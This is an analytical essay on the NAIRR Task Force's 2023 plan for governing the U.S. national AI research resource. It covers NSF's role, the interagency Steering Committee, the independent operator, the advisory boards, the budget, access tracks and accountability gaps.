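# The NAIRR Task Force's governance proposal: NSF as lead agency and an independent operating entity

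## What was the Task Force asked to design, and why did it choose this structure?

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a shared national system for giving U.S. researchers and students access to computing power, data, training and technical support for work on artificial intelligence. Its design comes from *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the final report of the NAIRR Task Force, a federal advisory committee that Congress had called for two years earlier. The Task Force proposed that universities, government laboratories and companies supply computers, datasets and software through a single portal, rather than that the country build one large machine. Most users would come from universities and colleges, non-profit organizations, government bodies and small companies with federal research grants.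 The Task Force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years.

The Task Force was trying to address unequal access to the resources needed for AI research. Much of this research depends on large datasets and a lot of computing power, which by the early 2020s were concentrated in big technology companies, wealthy universities and the national laboratories. The Task Force linked this concentration to a drain of researchers from universities to a few corporations. It also noted that private investment in AI more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, to about $93.5 billion, while the number of new companies fell. The people entering the field were also a narrow group. Hispanic graduates earned about 7 percent of the AI doctorates awarded to U.S. residents in 2020, and Black graduates earned 2 percent. The Task Force wanted the NAIRR to spur innovation, draw a wider range of people into the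 field, expand research capacity and advance trustworthy AI.

### Mandate, members and timetable

Congress created the Task Force in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The U.S. Code's *National AI Research Resource Task Force* section, 15 U.S.C. 9415, required the group to investigate whether a NAIRR was feasible and advisable, and to propose a roadmap for establishing and sustaining one. The roadmap had to name an agency or organization responsible for implementing, deploying and administering the resource. It also had to include a governance structure with oversight and decision-making authorities, and a model for setting strategic direction, making program decisions and managing resource allocation.

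The phrase "agency or organization" allowed the NAIRR to be housed outside government, and Congress did not require the body that administered it to set its strategy as well. Congress defined "ownership" as responsibility and accountability for implementing, deploying and developing the resource and for providing staff to do so. The Task Force divided that responsibility among several bodies.

The law required twelve technical experts, with four from the federal interagency committee on AI, four from higher education and four from private organizations. The co-chairs, one from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and one from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), filled two of the government seats. The other two went to Frederick Streitz of the Department of Energy's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards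 and Technology (NIST). The academic members were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Julia Lane of New York University, Michael Norman of the University of California, San Diego, and Dan Stanzione of the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The private members were Daniela Braga of Defined.ai, Mark Dean, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI and Andrew Moore of Google Cloud. Some members, most obviously Stanzione and Moore, worked for the kinds of organizations that might later supply the NAIRR with computing.

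The Task Force launched on June 10, 2021, and its members first met on July 28, according to the White House's *Readout of the First National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Meeting* (2021). They discussed governance at their third meeting, in October. The White House's *Readout of the Third National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force* (2021) reports that by then the group had more than 80 responses to a public request for information and was working toward consensus recommendations. The Task Force released an interim report on May 25, 2022.

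The final report was due by law six months later, and the Task Force finished about two months late. It had planned its last meeting for December 7, but the Federal Register's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force; Notice of Meeting* (2022), which announced a meeting to vote on the plan, came out only on December 19. Members voted in January, after eleven public meetings in all, and the plan became public on January 24 with the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023).

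Under the plan, NSF acts as the NAIRR's "administrative home" and funds and oversees the core operation through a Program Management Office of federal staff. A Steering Committee of senior officials from several agencies sets the direction. Its chair is the director of the National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO), a White House office. An outside organization chosen by competition, the Operating Entity, runs the NAIRR from day to day with advice from four boards. The computers and data stay with resource providers, which the participating agencies fund separately.

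### The management options

The NAIRR Task Force discussed five ways to manage the resource in its interim report, *Envisioning a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. One was a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which the government sponsors and an outside organization runs.

| Option | Advantages the Task Force gave | Risks or requirements it gave |
|---|---|---|
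| A new division in one agency | Clear ownership, authority and responsibility | Focus may narrow to that agency's mission; slow contracting and procurement |
| An interagency coordination office | Several agencies manage the resource together | New legal authorities to hire staff and acquire resources |
| A university | Existing administration for grants; a natural focus on students and academic researchers | None |
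| A consortium | Draws on each member's strengths; tends to be agile | Conflicts of interest; intellectual property issues |
| An FFRDC | Lasting capacity for long-term problems; can report to several agencies; can have special access to government data | Must have an autonomous operator, free from conflicts of interest |

This comparison is thin. The Task Force did not rank the options or estimate their costs, and it gave no drawback for a university. It acknowledged that other forms might exist and that each would need an assessment of its risks to data security, rights and privacy. Lynne Parker, then the OSTP co-chair, told reporters that the interim report covered the "what" and left the details of how to the final report, according to Federal News Network.

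The objections to management by one agency explain much of the eventual design. An agency tends to serve its own mission, so if one agency set the direction, researchers who depend on other agencies might find their needs unmet, however well it ran the system. The Task Force's complaint about procurement concerned how an agency would operate the system. Federal contracting rules can bring long lead times, which make it harder to keep up with fast-changing hardware. An interagency office would solve the mission problem but not the procurement problem, unless Congress gave the office new powers.

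The final plan combines features from several rows of the table. An interagency committee directs the resource, and a body outside government runs it. One agency still administers the operator's award, which preserves some of the clear responsibility that the Task Force saw as an advantage of single-agency management.

The Task Force also favored an outside operator because it wanted a permanent, expert workforce whose main job was the NAIRR. In its final report, it added that this staff should work with a high degree of objectivity. Earlier, a working group on security had called for competitive salaries for technical staff and noted that staffing needs might affect the choice of ownership and governance model, according to the slides for the Task Force's February 2022 meeting, *National AI Research Resource Task Force* (2022).

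It is less clear how far an outside operator would avoid slow procurement. Under the final plan, agencies would choose providers through joint funding rounds and sign the contracts themselves, using common terms. An agency could instead give the operator money to buy services directly from suppliers such as cloud companies, but the NAIRR Task Force expected this only in some cases. Of the $2.6 billion budget, $2.25 billion was for resources. So the operator would gain flexibility in its own hiring and agreements, but much of the resource money would still go through federal contracting.

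The Task Force never settled what kind of organization the operator should be. In May 2022 it was willing to accept an FFRDC, a university, a contractor, a non-profit organization, an institute or a consortium. The FFRDC had the longest list of advantages, and two of them suited the NAIRR well, namely access to government data and the ability to answer to several agencies at once. Yet the final report asked only for a distinct non-government organization, either an independent legal entity or a consortium, and mentioned FFRDCs as possible partners. The Task Force left the rest to be decided through the competition.

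Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which Li co-directed, had published its own proposal in 2021, *Building a National AI Research Resource*, by Daniel Ho and colleagues. The NAIRR Task Force cited the proposal in the interim report as evidence that only the largest firms could afford research in some subfields of AI. It did not cite the proposal when discussing who should manage the NAIRR, so it did not explain where it agreed or disagreed with Stanford's proposal on organization.

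### Cooperative stewardship

The Task Force based the split between a core operation and everything attached to it on a model called cooperative stewardship. It took the model from a 1999 National Research Council study of facilities that provide synchrotron radiation, neutrons and high magnetic fields to scientists from many disciplines.

A synchrotron shows how the arrangement works. Electrons circle in a large ring and give off intense X-rays, which scientists use at experimental stations around it. In the model, as the NAIRR Task Force summarized it, one clearly identified federal agency is the steward, responsible for designing, building, operating, maintaining and upgrading the core of the facility, which here is the ring. The steward brings in partners, including other agencies, companies and private institutions, to help plan, build and pay for the stations. A health agency could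 pay for a station suited to studying proteins without owning an accelerator.

The NAIRR has some of the same features. Its users would come from many fields, and several agencies would have reason to pay for the parts that served their own researchers. All users would also need common services, such as the portal, user support and a system for allocating computing time. No single partner has much reason to provide these for the others, so making one agency responsible for them is a sensible use of the model.

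The physical side of the analogy is much weaker. Partners at a synchrotron have to cooperate with the steward because their experimental stations are useless without the beam from the ring, whereas a university supercomputer works without the NAIRR's portal. The Task Force's interim report explicitly allowed providers to keep offering their machines to users independently, and the final plan allowed an agency to stop participating when the Steering Committee's membership came up for review. NSF would therefore have less leverage over its partners than the steward of a synchrotron has.

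The operator at the core of the NAIRR would also account for a small part of its cost. The Task Force budgeted $55 million to $65 million a year for the operator, or $330 million to $390 million over six years, compared with $2.25 billion for resources. It wanted a new $750 million round of resources every two years, each with a working life of six years. The partner agencies would have to keep funding the resources researchers would use, and if they stopped, the operator would have little to offer.

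The analogy fits data least well. The Task Force wanted data providers to control access to their holdings, and statutes protect much government data, so a steward cannot simply take charge of it. According to the Task Force's February 2022 slides, its technical working group considered linking separate computing centers a mature practice and pointed to two existing networks, XSEDE and the Open Science Grid, as examples to copy. The group found integrating data repositories and AI testbeds less mature. For computing, the Task Force therefore had much closer precedents than a synchrotron, at least on the technical side.

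The Task Force also changed the model when it adopted it. In the 1999 study, the steward is responsible for the core and engages the partners. NSF would fund and oversee the core, but the Steering Committee would set the NAIRR's strategic direction. The Task Force called the original model successful and conceded that every model has flaws, but it gave no example of a facility whose steward pays for the core while a committee of other agencies helps set the strategy.

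### The choice of NSF

The single-steward model required a choice among several plausible agencies. In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force had named the Department of Energy, NSF, the National Institutes of Health and NIST as agencies whose missions matched the NAIRR's objectives. Four departments and agencies each reported spending more than $200 million on AI research and development in fiscal year 2022: NSF, Energy, Defense, and Health and Human Services.

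In Box 4 of the final report, the NAIRR Task Force listed six attributes of an effective administrative home:

- a mission that fits the NAIRR's
- the capacity and capabilities to support the administrative work
- an existing relationship with AI researchers and the NAIRR's other constituents
- experience in supporting foundational research, research with a practical use in mind, and the translation of results into products and services
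- existing work on building a skilled workforce at several levels
- a focus on equity and diversity, with the ability to widen access to resources

The Task Force judged NSF suited to be the lead agency. NSF already had ties to researchers in computer science, other sciences, and engineering, and it had long funded computing facilities and services that scientists across the country use. The Task Force expected these relationships, and the trust that came with them, to let the NAIRR start quickly.

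This is a good argument that NSF was suitable, but it does not show that NSF was the best choice, because the Task Force did not assess any other agency against the list in Box 4. The list also favors a general funder of science and education. The Department of Energy would probably have been a stronger candidate if the Task Force had given weight to experience in running very large computers or guarding sensitive data. The law also gave NSF a role in the process by making its director responsible for setting up the Task Force and giving the agency one of the two co-chairs.

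The Task Force recommended NSF "by majority opinion", without giving a count, naming the members who disagreed or identifying the agency they preferred. The published accounts of its meetings don't provide these details either. Members discussed the administrative home on October 21, 2022, and the readout from the White House (2022) lists mission, management capacity, and diversity and equity as desirable characteristics, but doesn't mention any candidate agency or dissent. The following January, Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* reported that a majority had approved the full report, again without a tally or names. That vote was separate from the choice of NSF, and a member who wanted another agency could still have voted for the report.

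These accounts don't show whether the minority wanted a different agency or objected to having a single lead agency at all. They also contain no evidence that the members from an Energy Department laboratory and from NIST favored their own institutions.

### The dropped board of governors

For most of its existence, the Task Force had planned to put a board in charge of the operator. A governance working group's draft in the Task Force's February 2022 slides placed a board of directors above a director or chief executive. The board's members would have come from government agencies, small and very large companies, and universities. Separate boards would have reviewed ethics, scientific merit, data quality and progress on inclusion.

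The NAIRR Task Force kept the idea in its interim report that May, now calling it a "board of governors". The board would help set strategy and policy and oversee operations over the long term, and the NAIRR's executives would report to it. It would represent the research interests of several federal agencies, academia and the private sector. That version had no Steering Committee.

The structure changed over the following months. The White House (2022) reported that members discussed ownership and administration again on July 25 and returned to the governance structure on September 12, as one of several topics on which they wanted to ensure consensus. By the October meeting, they were discussing an agency-level home together with an interagency steering committee that would provide strategic direction and oversight.

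Once the plan included the Steering Committee, the board's job largely duplicated the committee's. The NAIRR Task Force explained in a note to the final report that oversight from both could give the operator conflicting directions. For example, if the board wanted more computing time for beginners and the committee wanted it for a few very large projects, the operator would have had no obvious way to decide whom to obey. The Task Force therefore made the operator's executives answerable to the Steering Committee, through the Program Management Office.

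In the note, the Task Force justifies having one overseer but does not explain why that overseer should consist only of federal officials, when the board would have included people from universities and companies. Elsewhere in the report, the Task Force argued that the federal government should be the NAIRR's principal sponsor, and agencies that pay for a system can reasonably expect to direct it. Still, under the final plan, people from academia and industry have no seats on the governing body. They sit on the advisory boards and the User Committee, which can advise the operator but do not govern it.

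## Who would decide what under the plan?

Under the plan, the federal officials on the Steering Committee would make most major decisions about the NAIRR, but they wouldn't control the money, which Congress would give to the agencies. The Operating Entity would write many of the NAIRR's rules, usually with approval from the federal bodies above it.

### The Steering Committee

The NAIRR Task Force wanted officials at about the level of deputy or assistant secretary on the committee, so that agencies' senior leaders would be committed to the NAIRR. They would come from agencies that invest heavily in AI research or have some other stake in the resource. Rotating co-chairs would serve alongside the NAIIO director. Agencies that had already spent a lot on AI and computing would lead at first, and others would join over time. The NAIIO would review the membership every three years.

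Besides setting strategy, the committee would approve the NAIRR's operating plan, its budget, the call for bids to run it and the choice of operator. It would also select the resource providers and decide how researchers could use the providers' resources. Once the system was running, the committee would define the main performance measures and publish recommendations every year.

These are broad powers, but the committee would depend on other bodies to use them. The Program Management Office would do most of the committee's staff work. The committee would approve a budget for the NAIRR but couldn't guarantee the money, because each agency would request its own funds from Congress and the plan gives the committee no power to make an agency pay for anything.

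The Task Force also didn't set the committee's number of seats or its voting rule. If the Department of Energy wanted one very large machine and the National Institutes of Health wanted secure storage for medical data, it isn't clear how the committee would decide.

### NSF and the Program Management Office

The Program Management Office inside NSF would have 8 to 10 dedicated federal employees, with expertise in areas such as computing infrastructure, data, AI research and ethics. The Task Force recommended that some of them, including some of the office's leaders, come on loan from other participating agencies. This would give those agencies a part in daily management in addition to a seat on the committee. In its later call for an operator, NSF kept this as an option by allowing the office to include representatives of partner agencies, according to Stanford's *NSF Foundations for Operating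 the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR-OC)*.

The office would turn the Steering Committee's decisions into calls for proposals, reviews and contracts. It would run the competition to choose the operator, administer the operator's contract and assess the operator's performance. It would also find the external evaluator, work with the operator on funding rounds for providers, and oversee how the NAIRR allocates its resources.

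The office would have a lot of work for eight to ten people. The NAIRR's total budget would be about $440 million a year, or $44 million to $55 million for each person in the office. This ratio overstates the burden somewhat, because other agencies would sign and pay for many of the provider contracts, and the Task Force allowed the office to grow.

NSF can't set the strategy, but it has some leverage because the operator can't start work until NSF makes the award. The Task Force did not explain what would happen if NSF and the committee preferred different bidders.

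### The Operating Entity

The operator would have a formal charter, whether it was a single organization or a consortium of partners such as universities and companies. An executive team would run it, with a director, a chief executive officer and a chief operating officer. The Task Force didn't explain how the director's job would differ from the chief executive's.

The NAIRR Task Force gave the operator five responsibilities:

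- connecting the resources that providers supply and coordinating their delivery
- developing the NAIRR's policies and procedures
- keeping its technology up to date
- advancing diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility throughout the NAIRR
- setting up the data collection and other mechanisms needed for evaluation and oversight

The operator would have the most freedom on technical matters. It would set the security standards for resources that join the NAIRR and the basic rules for making them work together. It would also choose how to build the user portal, and could hire a company to build it.

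On other matters, the federal bodies would decide on the operator's proposals. For example, the operator would recommend to the Steering Committee when to add or retire a resource. The committee and the Program Management Office would have to approve the operator's processes for allocating resources. The operator would also work with its Ethics Advisory Board to write the privacy and civil rights criteria for judging research proposals, then send the criteria through the office to the committee for review.

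The exception is a reserve of 5 to 10 percent of the NAIRR's total resources, which the operator's leaders could hand out at their own discretion. The Task Force wanted the NAIRR to be able to respond quickly to emergencies and unusual requests, and gave COVID-19 research as an example. At full capacity, the NAIRR was meant to provide 140 million to 180 million hours a year on computers with four graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. If the reserve consisted of computing time, it would be 7 million to 18 million hours a year, enough to give at least 7,000 researchers 1,000 hours each.

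### The advisory boards

The operator would set up at least four boards, counting the User Committee.

| Board | Members | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Science Advisory Board | People with management experience from science, public interest groups, the private sector, the general public and other large computing projects | Changing needs across scientific fields |
| Technology Advisory Board | Computing, data and security experts, mostly from industry and government | Computing and data systems, workforce training, privacy and security technology |
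| Ethics Advisory Board | Experts in ethics, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with representatives of users, scientific societies, advocacy groups and government | Fairness, bias, accessibility, AI risks, complaints |
| User Committee | AI researchers from several fields, with some members from industry and government | User needs, operations, new directions |

Each of the four boards would have 6 to 8 members. The operator would choose them after an open call, with input from the Program Management Office and the Steering Committee. Members would serve three-year terms, with about a third leaving each year. They would elect their own chair, who could stay for two more years. The boards would meet at least twice a year and give the operator's executives written guidance once a year. The operator would share this guidance with the two federal bodies.

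Among these advisory bodies, the Ethics Advisory Board would come closest to having a say in individual cases, because it would evaluate whether researchers were using the NAIRR ethically and would handle complaints. The User Committee could request particular resources, and the operator would have to evaluate its requests at least once a year but could turn them down.

### Choosing the operator

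The Program Management Office and the Steering Committee would write the call for bids together. The committee would develop the selection criteria, and the office would manage the review. The office would then recommend an operator, the committee would approve the choice, and NSF would make the award. Federal News Network described this more simply in January 2023, reporting that the office would select the operator.

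The NAIRR Task Force wanted the criteria to include at least these:

- experience managing initiatives that involve several agencies
- named key staff
- expertise in AI research and development
- a strong diversity plan
- the ability to keep to the timetable

The Task Force's criteria for choosing the operator don't include cost or experience in running large computing systems. The committee could add both, and probably would have to, since the operator's main job is to connect such systems. The Task Force also didn't weight its criteria, so the committee would decide how far a good diversity plan could make up for a limited record of working with federal agencies.

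The timetable was tight. The office and the committee would publish the call within six months of the program's launch, even though neither body existed yet and Congress had not yet provided the money. Officials would then review proposals, choose a winner and award the contract by month 12. The winner would offer the first services in month 21.

The provider competition would be even more rushed. The Task Force wanted the first call for proposals to come out within six months of the operator's award, or by about month 18. That would leave three months for centers to apply, win, sign contracts and connect their machines before the NAIRR opened. The Task Force therefore planned to open with existing computers and cloud services, and to give the first winners extra time to get ready.

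All these dates assumed that work would begin as soon as the report came out. The NAIRR would then have had an operator by January 2024 and its first users that October. NSF did not announce the NAIRR Operations Center until September 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026).

### The budget

Congress would fund the NAIRR partly through NSF and partly through the agencies that pay for resources. NSF's money would cover the operator and the external evaluator, and NSF could use some of it to staff the Program Management Office.

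| Year | Resource providers | Operating Entity | External evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $375 million | $70 million | $5 million | $450 million |
| 2 to 6, each year | $375 million | $60 million | $5 million | $440 million |
| Six-year total | $2.25 billion | $370 million | $30 million | $2.65 billion |

The Task Force rounded the total to $2.6 billion. Its figures are in 2022 dollars and don't account for inflation or falling GPU prices.

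Providers would receive $375 million a year because each $750 million funding round would be spread over two years. In a normal year, the operator's $60 million would include $10 million for the portal and for connecting resources, $5 million for data, and $15 million each for user support, technology development, and other costs such as governance and the advisory boards. The extra $10 million in the first year would go to the portal and data work. The Task Force based the operator's budget on a rule of thumb that running a complex computing system costs about 20 percent of the price of its resources each year. By that rule the operator would need $75 million, so $60 million looks a little low.

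To estimate the cost of the resources, the NAIRR Task Force started with one agency's spending on advanced computing between fiscal years 2016 and 2021. Researchers had asked for more time on the agency's systems than it could offer, and the Task Force calculated that meeting the demand would have cost more than $1 billion. About 19,000 people used the systems, so this came to roughly $53 million per 1,000 users. The Task Force then allowed for growth in the AI field and added data, software and training.

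This method gives a reasonable starting point, but it assumes that the average NAIRR user would need about as much computing as a typical user of existing research systems. People who train large AI models need far more, so the estimate could easily be too low if many of them used the NAIRR.

Congress might also fund the operator through NSF but give the other agencies little money for resources, or an agency might receive money for computing and spend it on a machine that mainly served its own researchers. The Steering Committee is supposed to coordinate the agencies, but it has no money of its own to cover a shortfall.

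### How a university would become a resource provider

A university computing center might ask for $100 million over six years to supply a new cluster of GPUs. The Task Force expected about 45 percent of such an award to pay for equipment and 55 percent for operations, so the center would spend about $45 million on the cluster and $55 million on staff, power and maintenance. The request would be well under the $200 million cap on a single award. The Task Force wanted each $750 million round to fund at least six awards, and no more than three of them could be for the maximum.

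The application would go through these steps:

1. The Program Management Office and the operator draft a funding call on behalf of several agencies. The Steering Committee decides what kinds of resources to seek.
2. The center submits its proposal, which has to include staff to support users of the cluster.
3. The office manages the review with help from the operator. The Steering Committee, or people it designates, selects the center on the basis of scientific and technical merit, cost effectiveness, and how well the cluster would advance AI research and widen access to it.
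4. One of the participating agencies signs a contract with the center and pays for the cluster.
5. The operator checks the cluster against its security and other standards and connects it to the portal, so that researchers can log in, submit work and track their use in one place. It recommends a date for opening the cluster to users, and the Steering Committee approves it.
6. The operator sets milestones for the center. The office, the committee and the advisory boards review them, and the operator posts them on the NAIRR website.
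7. An external evaluator reports on the center every year and carries out a fuller evaluation midway through the award. The operator chooses the evaluator for the midterm review, with the office's approval. The measures include waiting times for computing jobs, customer support and the quality of the documentation.
8. If the center falls short, it goes on probation. If it continues to fail, the NAIRR drops it.

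The Task Force did not say which body would decide on probation or how long probation would last. The operator would most likely decide, because it manages the providers from day to day and works with them to correct problems. The plan is a little clearer about removal. The operator recommends when to retire a resource, and the Steering Committee oversees the selection of providers, so the committee would presumably decide. The agency that signed the contract would then have to end it. The university could still run the cluster for its own researchers if it could afford to.

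The plan also has no rule for matching winners with agencies. If the committee selected the center but no agency wanted to pay for it, the application would stall at step 4. An agency could avoid this by funding a center outside the joint round, although the Task Force thought joint rounds would make the resources easier to coordinate.

A successful center would keep its place for up to six years and could compete again from the NAIRR's sixth year. By that year, the Task Force wanted at least 18 providers.

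### Who would grant researchers access

A federal agency or the operator would give researchers credits to spend on computing time, data storage and other services. The operator would design the processes for awarding credits, and the Steering Committee and the Program Management Office would approve those processes.

On the agency track, each participating agency would have a limited supply of credits and decide who received them. It could attach credits to a research grant, so that a scientist funded to study proteins would get the money and the computing together. It could also run a separate competition, or ask the operator to review requests on its behalf. An agency's limit would depend on factors such as its support for AI research, the resources it contributed to the NAIRR and the number of requests it received. The operator would enforce these limits but have no say in which researchers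 the agencies chose.

The operator would run the peer-review track. For small "startup" requests, worth about $1,000 or enough for one class over a semester, the operator's staff would check a simple form and reply in less than two weeks. Startup credits would usually last a year, and users could renew them. Larger research projects would need a full proposal that estimates the computing required. Panels organized by the operator would meet every quarter and could accept, reject or reduce a request, or send the researcher to a different resource.

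The operator could also sell extra time if the NAIRR had enough capacity. Buyers might include researchers who had used up their free credits, or larger companies that did not otherwise qualify. The income would go toward expanding the system.

Whoever controls the data would still set the rules for using it. A researcher who wanted confidential government records would still need approval through the existing process, even with an award of credits from the operator. All users would have to complete training on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties before getting access and every year after that.

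The Task Force did not fix the share of resources for each track. The operator would review the split regularly, with guidance from the Steering Committee and the Program Management Office. A larger agency track would help agencies support their own grantees and give the agencies a reason to keep contributing. But it would leave less for researchers without federal grants, including many of the newcomers the Task Force designed the NAIRR to serve.

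## Who could hold the operator and the agencies to account?

The operator's executives would answer to the Steering Committee through the Program Management Office. Resource providers would also answer mainly to the committee, although the operator would supervise them day to day. The plan puts no one above the committee. The committee would send a public report to the NAIIO every year, but the NAIIO's director would also chair the committee, so the chair would be reporting to their own office.

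The NAIRR Task Force added several safeguards that would let outsiders see how the system was working:

- public annual reports from the operator, including its reasons for wanting to add or drop resources
- published performance measures, open to public comment
- yearly reviews of the operator and the whole NAIRR by an outside evaluator
- a public registry of research projects, listing each project's team, data, questions, methods and expected results
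- confidential ways to report concerns about research

Appendix J of the final report is a draft bill that would turn the plan into law. The AI company Anthropic had suggested including draft legislation when it responded to OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022), which invited comments on the interim report. The bill makes some of the safeguards more specific. The registry would have to be updated at least every three months, and users, staff, providers and members of the public could report problems anonymously.

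The Task Force's example performance measures vary in quality. They include the number of workshops held and calls for proposals drafted, which the operator could increase without helping researchers. Waiting times and the range of institutions using the system would be more informative. The Task Force also wanted the evaluator to estimate what would have happened without the NAIRR, for example by looking at a research field with no shared federal computing system.

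The evaluator would look mainly at processes at first, at outcomes in years 4 to 6, and at broader effects in years 7 to 9. The Task Force's budget covers only six years, so Congress would have to decide whether to keep funding the NAIRR before it had much evidence on the broader effects.

The complaints system has a gap for complaints about the operator. The operator would design the system, and the Ethics Advisory Board that handles complaints would report to the operator's executives. The plan doesn't describe a separate way to take them to the Program Management Office. People could still go to NSF's inspector general, who can investigate complaints about any NSF award.

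### Responsibility for a failure

If researchers had to wait months for GPU time in the NAIRR's fourth year, the cause of the delay would determine who had to answer for it.

If the operator managed the system badly, NSF could use its ordinary powers as a funder to demand changes or end the award. The Task Force described probation and removal for a failing provider but no equivalent steps for a failing operator. Ending the award would also be disruptive, because the portal, user support and much of the allocation system would depend on the operator.

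It would be harder to hold anyone responsible if the Steering Committee chose the wrong mix of machines. The Task Force gave the committee "ultimate accountability" for the NAIRR's success, but each member would answer to the head of a different agency. The committee would also define the performance measures for the NAIRR as a whole. The Task Force planned separate measures for the operator and the providers, but none for the committee, NSF or the other agencies.

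If an agency cut its funding, the committee could only try to persuade it to pay, and the agency could leave at the next review of the committee's membership. The draft bill authorizes agencies to provide resources but doesn't require them to. Congress could restore the money, but different appropriations subcommittees handle the budgets of NSF, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, so no single subcommittee would be responsible for all of the NAIRR's funding.

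These problems follow from the text of the final plan. Respondents to the two requests for information could not have raised them, because both requests closed before the Task Force added the Steering Committee. The only public listening session, in June 2022, also took place before that change. Eight people spoke, and the session ended after about 55 minutes, though it was planned for two hours.

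The Task Force accepted some loss of accountability by dividing control among agencies, because a single agency in full control would probably serve its own researchers best. It counted on the committee's senior officials to keep their agencies committed, but those officials' successors might have other priorities.

The draft bill makes it clearer who would be accountable for daily operations. It makes the director of NSF responsible for establishing the NAIRR within a year. The head of the Program Management Office would be legally responsible for many jobs that the main report gives to the operator, including access rules, security requirements and the project registry. This official would act through the operator's director, and the office would oversee the appointment of that director and other senior staff. Congress could therefore question a specific federal official about a broken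 portal or a security failure, but it would still have no single person to question about a shortage that built up because several agencies each contributed too little.

### The advisory boards

The NAIRR Task Force called the advisory boards independent, but they would report to the executives they advise and rely on the operator's staff for support. In the main report, the operator also chooses their members, with input from the two federal bodies. In the draft bill, the operator's director recommends candidates and the head of the Program Management Office chooses the members. The bill's method would give the boards more independence, although the operator would still decide which candidates the office considered.

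The arrangement is reasonable for technical advice. An operator that wants to know which chips to support needs experts it can work with, and a board that gave orders would compete with the Steering Committee. The operator would also have to share each board's yearly guidance with the federal bodies, so it couldn't easily hide criticism. But the boards would also review the providers' milestones, and the Ethics Advisory Board would evaluate how researchers used the system. People doing this work may have to criticize the operator, and might hesitate if it controlled their reappointment.

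The bill also exempts the boards from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law on groups that federal agencies set up or use for advice. The Task Force worked under this law, so it announced its meetings in the Federal Register and held them in public. The exemption would replace most of the law's requirements with a shorter list of duties.

| Subject | Federal Advisory Committee Act | Draft bill |
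|---|---|---|
| Membership | Fairly balanced in points of view | People from government, companies, academia and public interest groups |
| Undue influence | Safeguards against influence by the appointing official or special interests | No rule |
| Meetings | Public notice in advance; generally open to the public | Dates published afterward, in a yearly report |
| Records | Minutes and working papers generally available to the public | A list of formal documents and summaries of recommendations |
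| Federal supervision | A federal officer approves the agenda and attends | No rule for meetings |
| Duration | Ends after two years unless renewed | No end date |

The yearly report would also name each board's members and their affiliations. A reader could learn, for example, that the Technology Advisory Board had met in March and recommended a new cloud service, but could not have attended the meeting and might not find out who had argued against the recommendation.

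The law would probably not apply to the boards under either version. The boards in the bill would probably be covered without the exemption, because a federal official would establish them and they would advise a federal office as well as the operator. The boards in the main report might not be covered, because a non-government body would set them up for its own use.

The Task Force explained some of its choices in notes to the bill, but not the exemption. The most likely reason for it is speed. The bill gives the Program Management Office three months to set up the first boards once the NAIRR exists, and chartering a federal advisory committee can easily take that long. This would justify a simpler way of starting the boards, but not closed meetings. Congress could waive the charter requirement and keep the rules on public notice, open meetings and undue influence.

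### The external evaluator

The NAIRR Task Force gave different accounts of who would choose and pay the evaluator. In chapter 3, the Program Management Office hires the evaluator with input from the Steering Committee. In chapter 5, the operator identifies "its external evaluator" in coordination with the office. The budget sets aside $5 million a year for evaluation, separate from the operator's money, but according to Appendix I, the evaluator should be paid from the operator's funds.

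The differences matter because the evaluator would judge the operator every year, and an evaluator that depended on the operator for its contract would have a reason to go easy on it. The Data Foundation, a non-profit that promotes the use of data in policymaking, had supported the interim report's call for outside evaluation in its response to OSTP and NSF, warning that a few evaluators close to the project might otherwise influence the findings. The Task Force kept the outside evaluator, but its conflicting instructions could still result in one that is too close to the project.

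The proposal most likely means that the Program Management Office would hire the evaluator and NSF would pay it from the separate budget line. The draft bill supports this reading because it makes the office responsible for identifying the evaluator. The operator would still have an important part, because it would build the systems that collect data on users, waiting times and results.

Letting the operator choose who reviews the providers at midterm is less of a problem, because the operator supervises the providers and the office has to approve its choice. However, the Task Force also suggested that one evaluator could assess the providers, the operator and the NAIRR as a whole in a single process. The operator would then be helping to choose its own evaluator. NSF could avoid this by choosing the evaluator for all the reviews itself.

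### Disputed research projects

In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force called for an ethics review process to vet all the NAIRR's resources and the research done with them. The final plan keeps a review of proposals but does not give the Ethics Advisory Board a veto.

A researcher might, for example, ask for computing time to train a system that guesses people's emotions from their faces. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group in Washington, had asked OSTP and NSF for strict limits on this kind of work. If the request came through the peer-review track, a panel organized by the operator would consider it under the published criteria. The Ethics Advisory Board could object, but the operator would make the final decision, and the plan doesn't mention an appeal.

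A project on the agency track would be harder to stop. The agency would decide who received its credits, and the Task Force didn't say whether the operator could refuse a project the agency had approved. A dispute would probably go to the Program Management Office and then to the Steering Committee, where the agency might have a seat. Under the draft bill, the head of the office would consult the board before setting up the review process and a process for auditing research, but the board would have no power to block anything.

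A practical argument against a general veto is that the board would be small and might meet only twice a year, while the NAIRR was meant to serve about 150,000 researchers at full capacity. The board could not check every project, but it could rule on the few that caused serious disagreement. Universities already have a model for this in their institutional review boards, which can block research on human subjects.

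The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study the social effects of technology, argued that reviewers would need expertise, independence, authority and, above all, enough resources. They also wanted reviewers to monitor projects after granting access. The final plan provides for expertise on the board, and the draft bill adds audits. But the board would have little authority or independence, and the budget has no separate figure for ethics review.

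Two other groups wanted stricter review for projects that used more computing power. Anthropic suggested to OSTP and NSF that about 30 percent of the NAIRR's computing capacity go to projects on the scale of industry models, and that these projects undergo an enhanced review of their effects on society. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization based in Oxford, proposed several levels of review. Researchers with small projects would describe their plans and agree to a code of conduct, and the NAIRR would make spot checks. The largest projects might need outside audits or tests in which experts try to make the system fail.

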